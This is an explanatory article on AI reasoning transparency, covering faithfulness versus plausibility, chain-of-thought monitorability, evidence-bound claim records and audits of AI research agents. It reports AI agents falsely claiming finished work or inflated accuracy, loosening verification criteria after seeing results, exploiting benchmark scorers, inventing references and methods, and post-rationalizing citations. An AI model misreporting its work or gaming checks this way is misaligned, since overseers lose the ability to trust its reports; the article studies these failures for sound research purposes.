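# Transparency of AI reasoning: checkable evidence and revisions, the computation behind the answer, and claims about an inner mind

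## What can it mean to call an AI system's reasoning transparent?

Transparency of AI reasoning is the degree to which people can see, follow and check why an AI system gave a particular answer. Interest in it has grown since 2024, when developers began to offer systems that write out their working before they reply. The word "transparent" covers several properties, and a system can have one without the others.

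Suppose a technician needs a pump that will lift water 12 metres. She gives an AI assistant a test report on pumps A and B. The assistant recommends pump B and cites the report. It adds that it first favoured pump A but switched after reading a table on page 4, which shows that A's flow drops sharply above 10 metres while B's stays steady up to 15 metres.

The technician can see and follow some reasons here. She can check whether the report supports the choice by opening it at page 4, but it is much harder to find out whether page 4 *produced* the choice. The assistant might have picked pump B whatever the table contained, perhaps because B's maker appeared more often in its training text, and then attached a respectable reason. If the table gives heights in feet and the assistant read them as metres, neither pump will do the job, and it matters whether a colleague who reads the answer would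 notice the error. Someone may also ask whether the system understands pumps at all.

The answers to these questions can vary independently. If the assistant chose pump B because of its maker's name, the report may support the choice even though it had no influence on it. If the assistant misread the units on page 4, that page led to the choice but doesn't support it.

### From a question to an answer

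The assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It picks one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. The program is a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes neural networks as layers of connected nodes that turn data into increasingly abstract representations. Training sets the strengths of the connections, called weights. The activations are the numbers that the nodes compute while processing a particular text, so they differ from one question to the next, and all of the model's processing of page 4 happens in them.

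A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is text that the model generates before its answer. As the software developer Armin Ronacher explains, the model writes into a scratchpad, special markers separate the scratchpad from the answer, and ordinary software sends the two to different places. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces the practice to a prompting trick from 2022. Models did better on simple logic and maths problems when users gave them worked examples or just asked them to think step by step. A reasoning model is a language model trained to generate such text without the prompt, and OpenAI's o1 was the first, in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, a single response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these reasoning tokens.

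Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide to the Claude models, has a small example. A user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the displayed working runs:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last remainder before zero is 21, so the answer is 21. Anyone can check those lines and confirm that the method is valid and the answer is right. This check doesn't show whether the model reached 21 through those divisions. The model computes each token from all the text before it, so the trace can influence the answer, but only experiments can establish how much it does in a given case.

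An agent is a system that can also act, with limited human oversight. The pump assistant would become one if it could search a catalogue, open the test report by itself and place the order. Ordinary software can log which file an agent opened, when, and what page 4 contained. This log is evidence that the model did not write. Some designs build on this by letting the system assert a claim only with a pointer to checkable evidence, and by logging each change of answer with the evidence that prompted it. "Evidence-bound loop" is a descriptive label for this cycle, not a settled term in the field. The record is the stored list of claims, evidence pointers, checks and revisions that the loop produces.

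### Six properties and how each can fail

| Property | What it means | How it could fail in the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | An observer has access to some account of the reasoning | The technician's screen shows "buy pump B" and nothing else |
| Legible | The intended reader can follow the account | The account runs to forty pages of private abbreviations |
| Plausible | The account convinces a reader | The reasons are accurate but look so odd that she dismisses them |
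| Faithful | The account matches what actually produced the answer | The answer credits page 4, but the maker's name drove the choice |
| Supported | The evidence gives good reason to accept the claim | The table on page 4 is in feet, so neither pump reaches 12 metres |
| Monitorable | A given reviewer can detect a given behaviour from the trace or output better than a stated baseline | The misread unit is there in the trace, and the reviewer passes it |

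None of the six is a measure of understanding, and people could still disagree about whether a system with all of them understands pumps.

Visibility is the least demanding of these. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats it purely as disclosure, meaning only that something is available to an observer. Legibility also requires that the reader can understand what is disclosed, so it depends on who is reading. A pump engineer may be able to follow a trace that the purchasing department cannot. Legibility is also distinct from auditability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists the two as separate principles among its ten for managing the risks of agents.

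Li and colleagues count a reasoning step as faithful only if the network's activations encode its content and that encoding causally contributes to the output. Encoding alone is not enough, because a network can represent the fact that page 4 favours pump B without using it. They distinguish faithfulness from mechanistic localizability, which requires that researchers can find a compact component inside the network and predictably change the behaviour by intervening on it. A trace could be faithful to a computation that is too spread out for anyone to localize.

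The term "monitorability" needs the most care because it is easy to use without stating the whole claim. Li and colleagues define a behaviour as monitorable for a class of monitors, which may be people or other AI systems, only if those monitors do better than a baseline on held-out test cases. If nine in ten of the assistant's recommendations are sound, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 90% of the time, so a monitor's score of 90% is no evidence of monitorability. The result also depends on who is monitoring, because an engineer may notice a measurement in feet that a clerk would miss.

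A trace can be faithful without being monitorable. In the version with the misread units, the trace can faithfully spell out the error in plain words, and the reviewer can still miss it. And a reviewer who already knows which pump the site needs will catch a wrong recommendation without reading the trace at all. Faithfulness should often help a monitor, but it can't replace testing the monitor.

Support is a relation between a claim and some evidence, so unlike the other properties, it doesn't depend on the model, and a competent person who has the report can judge it. Hazem Zohny's *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* discusses AMIE, a Google system for medical conversations and care planning that sets out its deliberation step by step and cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. Zohny separates this sort of "reasoning transparency" from mechanistic transparency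 (how the system works inside), data transparency (what developers trained it on) and organisational transparency (who deploys it and answers for it). He allows that some of the stated deliberation may be justification after the fact, but a clinician can still look up a cited guideline and check whether the advice agrees with it. He suggests that the citations may deserve more weight than the appearance of deliberation.

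That seems right for the current recommendation, but it is a weaker guide to the next one. If the pump assistant really chooses pumps by the maker's name, today's citation may check out, but next month the assistant may choose the wrong pump for the same reason and give an equally convincing citation. People can often verify a single answer without faithfulness, but to predict the system's behaviour they need to know what causes it.

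### Plausible and faithful explanations

The field's two main terms, plausibility and faithfulness, predate reasoning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers who built explanations for language-processing models kept conflating the two. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper's simplest example is a system with an extra component that writes a justification for each decision, having learned from justifications written by people. Such a component will produce convincing text, but nothing in its training ties that text to how the system decided.

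They worried that a judge might see a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistake the explanation for the model's actual grounds. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judges should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. If people knew how the model reasoned, they wouldn't need the explanation, so when they rate one they can only rate how good it looks. Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanations doesn't help either. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight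 misstates what the model relied on.

What can one test instead? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the existing methods:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

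The last of these assumptions justifies testing the pump assistant by deleting page 4 and seeing whether its choice changes. But the result can mislead. If page 7 repeats the same figures, the choice will stay the same even though the assistant used page 4. The first assumption looks doubtful as it stands, since two pupils can get the same sums right by different methods. Jacovi and Goldberg presented the assumptions as the field's working definitions and did not defend them.

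They also argued that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation is shorter than the process it explains, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which the two diverge. Judged by degree, an explanation can be faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and researchers' proxies for it rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

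### Four levels of access

People may mean quite different things by "the model's reasoning". Li and colleagues distinguish four, in order of distance from the computation: the internal computation itself, including the activations; the raw reasoning trace; a processed trace, which has been summarised, filtered or compressed; and the reader-facing explanation in an interface or report. Each step outward can lose something a reviewer needs or add something that was not there before.

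The raw trace can omit things the network computed in its activations, such as a preference for a familiar maker. It can also include text that reads like a reason but played no part in the result.

Li and colleagues expect hedging, backtracking and self-correction to disappear when a raw trace is processed, and they warn that a summary can overstate how coherent the reasoning was or introduce unsupported claims. Suppose that the assistant's raw trace contains the line "heights on page 4 may be in feet, probably metres, go with B". A fair summary might read "compared flow at the required height and selected pump B". That summary contains nothing false, but it omits the doubt about units that would have prevented a bad purchase. The explanation written for the reader may depart further from the trace for the sake of clarity, company policy or persuasion, and read "pump B is the best choice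 for your site".

Users of the leading commercial models do not get the raw reasoning trace. Anthropic states that the thinking text it returns is "never the raw chain of thought". The text is a summary written by a different model from the one that did the work, and Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models return it only if the programmer requests it. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and supplies a summary on request, according to the edition of its guide that covers GPT-5.5. Google states in its Gemini documentation that customers pay for the full thoughts, although the interface outputs only a summary. The companies' reasons for withholding the trace include preventing misuse.

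The raw trace is available for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to its open-weight models, says that software serving them should return the raw trace by default, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models do not offer this. Anyone with the weights can also record the activations. Outside researchers can therefore study the two inner levels mostly on open models, and applying their findings to the closed systems that most people use requires a further argument.

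Even specialists confuse the levels. In 2026 a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a well-known open problem in geometry, and Sébastien Bubeck, a member of the company's technical staff, told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. The company had actually released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Mathematicians can still check the proof, since its validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But a reader who wanted to learn how the model found it would be relying on the summary instead of the original chain of thought.

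## How does a loop that binds claims to evidence work?

The loop stores each claim with the evidence for it. If that evidence no longer holds, the system can find and withdraw every claim that depended on it. The idea predates language models. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) described a program that attached justifications to its beliefs and used them to keep the beliefs up to date. Several recent papers that propose designs for AI agents cite Doyle's 1979 paper on the subject.

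A justification in a truth maintenance system is often a set of other beliefs, but it can also be the absence of one. A program might assume that a pump works because it has no belief that the pump is broken, and plan a water delivery on that assumption. If it then learns that the pump is broken, the system reassesses every belief that depended on the assumption and withdraws the delivery plan. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning, because new information can remove conclusions as well as add them.

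The stored justifications also help when the program runs into a contradiction. Doyle's system followed the recorded dependencies back to the assumptions responsible, whereas a simpler program would undo its steps one by one, starting with the latest, until the contradiction disappeared. Doyle's system also stored a summary of the cause to avoid the same failure later.

Language models complicate this in two ways. First, a model's tendencies are stored in its weights, which editing a record doesn't change. The model may produce a withdrawn claim again the next time somebody asks, and the loop can only stop the claim at the check. In Doyle's system, by contrast, the stored justifications determined what the program believed, so it dropped any belief that lost its justification. Second, agents keep their memories in ordinary prose. *PACMI* (2026) describes a truth maintenance system for such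 memories, in which a language model has to infer how new evidence affects old entries. If it misses a connection, an outdated claim stays in memory.

### The record and its two rules

Designs differ in detail, but a simplified version of the cycle has six steps. Take the assistant that recommended pump B:

1. The system proposes a claim, such as "pump B's flow stays steady up to 15 metres".
2. It attaches a pointer that someone else could follow: the table on page 4 of the test report, in the edition of a given date.
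3. A checker follows the pointer. Ordinary software can confirm that the page exists and contains the figure. Whether the table bears out the claim is usually a judgement for a person or another model.
4. The system admits the claim if it passes, and otherwise rejects it or sends it back for another attempt.
5. It logs the claim, the pointer and the result of the check.
6. If the evidence changes, say because the laboratory corrects its report, the system re-examines every claim that rested on it and logs what it withdrew and why.

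The record is then a list of entries, each written as (claim, evidence, status), for example ("pump B's flow stays steady up to 15 metres", report page 4, admitted). Two rules set the status. Let *V* be the set of evidence items that have passed their checks. Each claim has one or more bundles of support, each meant to be enough on its own to support the claim.

- **Admission rule:** admit a claim if at least one of its bundles consists entirely of items in *V* and claims that the system has already admitted.
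- **Retraction rule:** when an item leaves *V*, clear the list of admitted claims, apply the admission rule again starting from *V* alone, and withdraw every claim that doesn't come back.

Starting again from *V* matters because claims can support each other in a circle. Suppose the assistant holds that pump B is reliable because its maker is reputable, and that the maker is reputable because pump B is reliable. If the system only checked whether each claim was supported by another admitted claim, it would never remove either one. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026), which adapts Doyle's method to a company's shared knowledge, counts such a pair as unsupported unless it rests on some evidence.

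The words "at least one" also matter because a conclusion can have more than one source. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) examines what happens when someone retracts a paper after an agent has extracted facts from it. If the system deletes only those facts, summaries built on them remain, with no mention of the paper. If it deletes everything downstream, it also removes conclusions that a second, independent source still supports. Keeping old versions doesn't solve this, because a system that can restore an earlier state still has no record of what depended on what.

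Neither rule covers evidence that contradicts a claim but leaves the claim's support intact. *AutoResearch* (2026), which compares a research system's records with older truth maintenance designs, marks such a claim as contested instead of treating the conflict as a logical contradiction, which would require giving up an assumption. That seems sensible when neither side is clearly right, but it leaves the decision to whoever reads the record.

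### A worked retraction

In this invented example, an agent is testing a new way to train an image classifier. The existing classifier gets 80% of the test images right. The agent's first run reports 85%, so the agent claims a gain of 5 points. A check confirms that the run finished and that its accuracy file contains the figure 85, so the system accepts the claim.

The agent bases two more claims on that one: the new method beats a rival that adds 3 points, and the team should therefore switch to the new method. The agent also claims, based on the run's timing log, that training takes two hours.

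A later check finds that the agent didn't score the images that the task specified. It had used the images on which it tuned the method, which make the result look better than it is. The accuracy file leaves *V*, and the system applies the retraction rule. The agent then runs again with the right images and gets 81.2%, a gain of 1.2 points.

| Claim | Evidence | After run 1 | After the check | After run 2 |
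|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: the method adds 5 points | Accuracy file, run 1 | Admitted | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| C2: it beats the rival | C1 and the rival's result | Admitted | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| C3: the team should switch | C2 | Admitted | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| C4: training takes two hours | Timing log, run 1 | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| C5: the method adds 1.2 points | Accuracy file, run 2 | – | – | Admitted |

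The log entry for the revision would read something like "C1 withdrawn: run 1 used tuning images; see C5". The system followed the links to find that the recommendation to switch came from the faulty run, so nobody had to remember the connection.

C4 survives only because it cites the timing log. If the agent had cited "run 1" for everything, the system would have rejected a good claim about training time. This is why *Keep Your Receipts* recommends breaking an agent's output into narrow claims, each with its own evidence. C3 could also have survived if it had a second bundle. For example, if the agent had recorded that the new method halves the electricity bill and that this alone justified switching, the recommendation would have stood without C2.

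The example also shows that the loop's reliability depends on what the check tests. The first check admitted a false claim because it only compared a number with a file. That kind of check would also admit C5, even though the gain it reports could easily be luck. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 1.3 points, and the gain is only 1.2 points.

### Checks that software can run

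*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a loop for agents that run machine-learning experiments. It addresses false reports, such as an agent claiming to have finished a task when there is no output file, or claiming 94.3% accuracy when the metrics file contains 76.2%. EviBound uses MLflow, an open-source program that records each experimental run's status, measurements and output files under its own identifier. An agent that falsely reports "training complete" can't produce a working identifier unless it has logged a run.

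Before anything runs, the agents write a contract listing what would count as proof: a run identifier, measurements with permitted ranges, the names of the output files, and the status "finished". Three agents with different roles review it at an *approval gate*. Every field must be filled in, with no placeholders such as "TBD", and all three agents must approve the contract with a confidence of at least 0.7.

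After the run, a *verification gate* queries MLflow to check that the run exists, that it finished and that every promised file is there. It compares measurements with their permitted ranges only if the contract marks them as required. A task that fails goes back to the stage that could fix it, with at most two retries per stage. A claims ledger records the identifier, measurements, files and verification time of each task that passes, so anyone with access to MLflow can repeat the queries.

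Chen tried three arrangements on eight small tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, in all of them.

| Arrangement | Tasks verified | Counted as false claims | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for self-criticism, no gates | 0 of 8 | 8 | 24 minutes |
| Verification gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 | 2 | 28 minutes |
| Both gates | 7 of 8 | 0 | 26 minutes |

(The middle row has two values because Chen's summary and task-by-task results disagree.)

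The agents in the first row claimed success on all eight tasks, and Chen could verify none of the claims. They were not required to log anything to MLflow, so some of them may have done the work and left no proof.

Chen defines a false claim as a task that the system marks as verified although its evidence fails validation. The verification gate is designed to withhold that mark from such tasks, so the zero in the last row shows little more than that the gate works as programmed.

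By that definition, the two false claims in the middle row shouldn't count either. In one case the agent promised eight measurements and logged five. In the other it gave a placeholder for the run identifier and didn't save its output. Chen reports that the gate rejected both claims, so the verification gate alone seems to have let no false claim through. The approval gate added efficiency by stopping the two badly specified tasks before they wasted a run, and both then succeeded on a corrected contract. But it also blocked an eighth task, a chart export, over placeholder values, and the arrangement without an approval gate had completed that task.

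The correction to one of those contracts is a little worrying. The task with eight promised measurements passed after the system cut the contract to the five that the code could produce. EviBound also sends a contract back for revision whenever a measurement falls outside its permitted range, on the grounds that the criteria may have been too strict. Sometimes they will have been, but an agent that can loosen the criteria after seeing the result can get most things through a gate. The log would record the change, but somebody would have to read it to notice.

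Chen ran each task once and argues that this is enough because a run identifier either exists or doesn't. The check does give a definite result for each run, but the agent may save its files on one attempt and fail to on the next. With seven successes in eight tries, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 47% to over 99%, which easily includes the middle row. The eight tasks also came from one narrow field, and the paper describes them inconsistently. It presents one task variously as loading a set of photographs, training on handwritten digits, and recovering from an import error.

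I would therefore treat EviBound as a clear demonstration of the mechanism and as weak evidence about how well it works.

EviBound can also admit a claim based on a faulty run. In the worked example, the faulty first run existed, finished and saved a file with a believable accuracy number, so EviBound would have admitted the 5-point gain unless the contract had named the correct test images.

### Checks that take judgement

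Whether an experiment tests the hypothesis it was meant to test is beyond a file lookup. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EviGraph*, gave that job to a language model. Their research agent keeps its work as a graph, a network of nodes joined by links, with six types of node and five types of link:

problem → *identifies* → gap → *motivates* → hypothesis → *tested by* → experiment → *produces* → finding → *supports* → claim

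A gap here means a shortcoming in earlier research. Each node records the details a checker needs, such as the datasets, code and measures for an experiment. Chains can branch and merge because one hypothesis may need several experiments and several findings may jointly support one claim. No link type means "contradicts", so a chain can represent a finding against a claim only as failing to support it.

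An inspector, a prompted language model, looks for neighbouring nodes that don't fit together. A hypothesis is weak if it doesn't address its gap or if the agent can't test it. A finding is weak if it disagrees with the experimental logs. The system looks for the earliest weak node, because rewording a claim does little good when the hypothesis behind it is the problem. It then removes the nodes that depended on the weak one, and specialised agents rebuild the chain from that point down.

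In one run, the task was to classify short texts. The agent's surviving hypothesis was about attention patterns inside a language model, but the research gap that supposedly motivated it was that other researchers' classifiers were over-engineered. A check like EviBound's would have passed the run, because the experiment had run without error and every stage had finished. The inspector flagged the mismatch between the hypothesis and the gap. The system then rebuilt the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim, in that order, and left the rest of the graph unchanged.

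Repairs can also make things worse, so EviGraph saves a version of the graph after each one. If a round of repairs increases the number of weak nodes or breaks a valid chain, the system goes back to a saved version that keeps all the previously valid chains, choosing the one with the fewest weak nodes. It starts writing a paper only when every remaining claim rests on a complete, valid chain. If the budget runs out first, it returns its work marked "incomplete".

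Ren and colleagues compared EviGraph with two other research agents on 45 tasks, with the same underlying model in all three.

| System | Claims with traceable support | Reported numbers that match the logs |
|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.85% | 87.73% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27% | 53% |
| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.15% |

EviGraph did best on support and second best on numbers. The system writes a paper only when every retained claim has a validated chain, yet about 62% of the claims in its finished papers had no traceable support. Ren and colleagues attribute this partly to the measure, because the language model that extracts claims from each paper picks up vague or implicit ones that are hard to ground. This is plausible, but the writing stage may also add claims that were never in the graph, or the inspector may approve chains that it shouldn't. The published figures aren't enough to tell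 these explanations apart. Vagueness is a less convincing explanation for the 12% of reported numbers that didn't match the logs, although a language model did that matching too.

It is also unclear which part of EviGraph produces the gains. Ren and colleagues didn't test the system with individual components removed, because they consider the components too interdependent for the results to mean much. The gains might come from the inspection and repair, or from the small pilot experiments that filter out poor hypotheses at the start.

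EchoTrust, presented in *Evidence-Based Actor-Verifier Reasoning for Echocardiographic Agents* (Huang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), also uses one model to propose answers and another to check them. It answers multiple-choice questions about echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. An "actor" gives an answer, the evidence for it and a confidence score. A "verifier" checks whether the evidence supports the answer and fits the video. If it finds a problem, a "retry actor" uses the verifier's criticism to answer again, and the verifier checks the new answer too. The system switches to the new answer only if it is better supported than the old one.

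In one case, the actor was asked whether there was fluid around the heart and answered no, with a confidence of 0.88. The verifier reported a small amount of fluid, and the retry actor correctly changed the answer to yes.

The actor alone was right 62% of the time, and the full system 76%. In a breakdown of 100 cases, the full system changed its answer 27 times. Of those changes, 20 corrected a wrong answer, 6 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 1 replaced a wrong answer with another wrong answer. If changes were equally likely to help and to harm, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 6 would occur only about 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. It's less clear that checking the evidence produced it, because Huang and colleagues report no comparison with a system that answers twice without the verifier's criticism.

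The six spoiled answers matter in a clinic, and they also show that a revision can come with a stated reason and still be wrong, as about a quarter of the switches were here. The stated reason can be muddled even when the revision is right. In a question about high blood pressure in the artery to the lungs, the actor answered "mild". The verifier correctly found "moderate" but labelled that finding as supporting the actor. The system's final answer was right, but its log entry contradicted itself.

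EchoTrust also uses a different kind of evidence from EviBound. An MLflow entry is a software record of a run, whereas EchoTrust's findings are sentences that a model generates about a video. EchoTrust's actor and verifier are adapted from the same model, so they may make the same mistakes. A finding is still useful because a cardiologist can check it against the video, but a second model's agreement does not replace that check.

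### What the record secures

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes an open specification for the record that should accompany an AI system's answer. It defines each property and the conditions under which that property fails, and three of its definitions fit the loop closely.

| Property | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claim support | The evidence actually supports the claim | The evidence is irrelevant, contradicts the claim or supports only part of it |
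| Evidence visibility | A reviewer can find and inspect the evidence for a claim, including its location, version and context | The evidence is missing or inaccessible, or the pointer is too coarse for the claim |
| Evidence recoverability | Someone can later reconstruct the path to the evidence from the recorded versions and settings | An update to the documents, the search index, the model or its policies makes the path impossible to restore |

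A system can have one of these without the others. If the assistant cites the right table and the laboratory later overwrites the report, the claim had support but the evidence can no longer be recovered. If the assistant cites a 200-page manual for a single flow rate, the manual may contain the number, but the evidence isn't visible to the reader.

A well-built loop can greatly improve visibility and recoverability, which depend mostly on careful storage. Support is harder to ensure because a person or a program has to judge it. Ozturk and Aydiner tested whether an automatic score based on the words shared by a claim and its evidence could distinguish evidence that contradicted the claim from evidence that didn't address it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method got 0.008, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. This is probably because a sentence denying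 a claim uses much the same words as the claim.

Evidence can support a claim well even if the model didn't use it. In one of Ozturk and Aydiner's experiments, the software selected documents containing the right answer in 221 cases, but in 118 of them it cut the relevant text before it reached the model. A log of the selected documents would not have shown these cuts. A repaired version of the software kept the text in all 221 cases. A system can also accurately log and sign a wrong answer, so an intact record doesn't show that the answer is true.

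The specification is more developed than the evidence that anyone can meet it. Ozturk and Aydiner work for the organisation that develops the reference implementation. When they ran six checks on a record from the live system, the record passed one and failed three, and the other two couldn't be measured. Their tests of human-judged support and of recoverability are still proposals.

The three definitions mention claims, evidence, reviewers and system settings, but none refers to a mind. Ozturk and Aydiner state that their model is "not an explanation of model-internal reasoning". Doyle wrote of a computer that could "understand and reason about its own reasoning faculties", but the abilities he went on to describe were looking up and updating stored justifications. A short script that copies figures from a spreadsheet and records the cell and file version for each could satisfy all three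 definitions.

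## Do the recorded evidence and revisions account for the answer?

A complete record can still give a false idea of where an answer came from. When the pump assistant cites page 4 for its choice of pump B, the loop's checks can establish whether the page exists and, with some judgement, whether it supports that choice. Reading page 4 can't establish whether it influenced the choice, because influence is a fact about the assistant.

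### Testing influence

To test influence, a researcher asks the assistant the same question with page 4 in its input and then without it. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the researcher repeats both versions many times and compares how often each answer appears. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) calls the difference the counterfactual attribution score of a document *d* for a claim *c*:

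CAS(*d*, *c*) = Pr(*c* | *d* present) − Pr(*c* | *d* removed)

If the assistant recommends pump B in 90 of 100 runs with page 4 and in 30 of 100 without it, the score is 0.6 and the page made a large difference. If it recommends pump B in 90 runs either way, the score is 0. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that measuring how strongly the network attended to page 4 can't replace this test, because a passage that matches the answer will correlate with it whether or not the answer depended on the passage.

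A score of 0 is hard to interpret, because the same information may also be in another document or in the model's weights. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document that names Berlin. The model will still answer Berlin without the document, so the score is 0 even if it copied the word from the document the first time.

Altering the document partly solves this problem. If the altered document names Bonn and the answer changes from Berlin to Bonn, the model evidently used it. But if the answer stays Berlin, the model may have read the document and reasonably rejected it. The test works best with facts the model can't have learned in training, such as the flow rate of an invented pump.

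### Correct citations that played no part

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, used the Berlin example to separate two properties of citations. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first searches a collection of documents and then adds what it finds to the model's input. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful only if three conditions hold:

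- the document is among those the system retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Under this definition, a citation is faithful only if the source supports the choice. If a table in feet misled the assistant, citing it would be unfaithful even though the table caused the choice. "Influence" is therefore a better word for the causal condition alone.

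The concern is post-rationalization, in which the model answers from its weights and then attaches a passage that agrees. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and retrieves two documents, one that names Berlin as the capital and another that only praises its nightlife. A reader can spot the mistake if the model cites the nightlife document. But if it cites the first document, the reader can't tell from the output whether the model used it or already knew the answer.

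Some systems write the whole answer before searching for sources, so their citations are always post-rationalized. Citations written along with the answer can be faithful. Wallat and colleagues tested these, using an approach adapted from earlier experiments on written reasoning, and the highest rate of post-rationalization they found was 57%.

A newer reproduction, Khan and Bhuyan's *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), found a lower rate. It added a control to the existing method and used four sets of questions. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. The paper also compared an ordinary model with three search agents that other developers had trained from it by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when software can confirm its final answer. The agents post-rationalized about as often as the original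 model, and one was slightly worse. This isn't very surprising, since the reward didn't depend on how the agent reached its answer.

Both experiments found correct-looking citations that the answer didn't depend on. The drop from 57% to one in seven isn't evidence that systems have improved, because the method changed and 57% was a maximum. Khan and Bhuyan also used only free computing time, so their models were presumably small. We can't infer much from either number about the rate in today's leading commercial systems.

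### Evidence that arrives after the answer

These results suggest a serious objection to the evidence-bound loop. The assistant could choose pump B because of the maker's name, then look for a supporting passage, find page 4, and log it with the right edition and a successful check. Every entry in the record would pass, because the admission rule doesn't cover whether the assistant found the evidence before or after choosing its answer.

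The usual reply is that people can check whether the evidence supports an answer regardless of what caused the answer, just as they can check a proof. This reply seems good enough for a buyer who has one pump to choose and time to read page 4.

This is less reassuring when readers can't easily judge whether a document supports a statement. Wallat and colleagues give the examples of law and medicine, where the documents are complex and checking a statement against them takes expertise. Readers without that expertise tend to treat a citation as a sign that the system consulted the document, but post-rationalization makes that sign unreliable.

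The objection also applies to retraction. If the laboratory withdraws page 4, the loop withdraws the recommendation. But if the assistant chose pump B because of its maker's name, it can search for another passage that favours pump B and resubmit the recommendation. The log would show a proper withdrawal and a proper new claim, even though the assistant would have recommended pump B either way.

The reply also depends on the evidence holding up when somebody does check it. Auditors have started to measure how often it does for AI systems that carry out research.

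### Audits of research agents

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, proposed a standard called Chain-of-Evidence. Every claim in a research paper must trace, through a recorded chain, to a source that grounds it. The type of claim determines what the chain must contain:

- **Citation claims** need a real publication whose content matches the description of it.
- **Numerical claims** need a recorded output, such as a line in an experiment's log.
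- **Claims about method** need code that does what the text describes.
- **Conclusions** need to follow from the other claims by reasoning that a reader can verify.

The Google Cloud team then ran four integrity checks on finished papers. *Score verification* re-runs the submitted program in the benchmark's official scorer and compares the result with the score in the paper. *Specification violation* looks for code that breaks the task's rules, for example by exploiting the scorer. *Reference verification* looks up each bibliography entry in scholarly databases. *Method-code alignment* compares the paper's description of its method with the program. Language models judge specification violation and method-code alignment by majority vote. None of the four checks tests whether a paper's conclusions follow from its evidence.

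Five research agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote 15 papers on problems in computer systems, such as cutting the cost of moving data between cloud providers. The table shows the number of failures.

| System | Score not reproduced | Task rules broken | References not found | Method misdescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 10 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 7 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 12 of 15 |
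| DeepScientist | 1 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 10 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 3 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 3 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 1 of 15 |

(Scores cover 12 papers per system because one task's score depends on the speed of the hardware.)

Doing well on one check didn't predict doing well on another. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores reproduced, but a fifth of its references matched no publication and two-thirds of its papers misdescribed the program. AutoResearchClaw's writing stage had no access to the code's logic, so it invented methods to fit the results. One of its papers reported a score within 3% of the re-run but credited it to a system called STAR, whose three components were all missing from the code.

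Some of the failures are less serious than they look. Several of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed in the re-run because helper files were missing, so the crashes don't show that the original scores were false. Its three bad references all cite the same real paper under an informal title. Meng and colleagues attribute most of AI Scientist-v2's rule-breaking to a poor fit between its design and these tasks, and advise against comparing it with the other systems on rule-following or method.

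ScientistOne's results also deserve some suspicion because the same team designed the system and the audit around one standard, which made a good result likely. Its zero for rule-breaking is generous too. The code behind one ScientistOne paper used the same loophole that got AI-Researcher flagged, but only one of the five model judges objected, so it didn't count. DeepScientist was not flagged either, with two of the five judges objecting. Humans confirmed the violations that the judges flagged, but nobody systematically searched for violations the judges missed.

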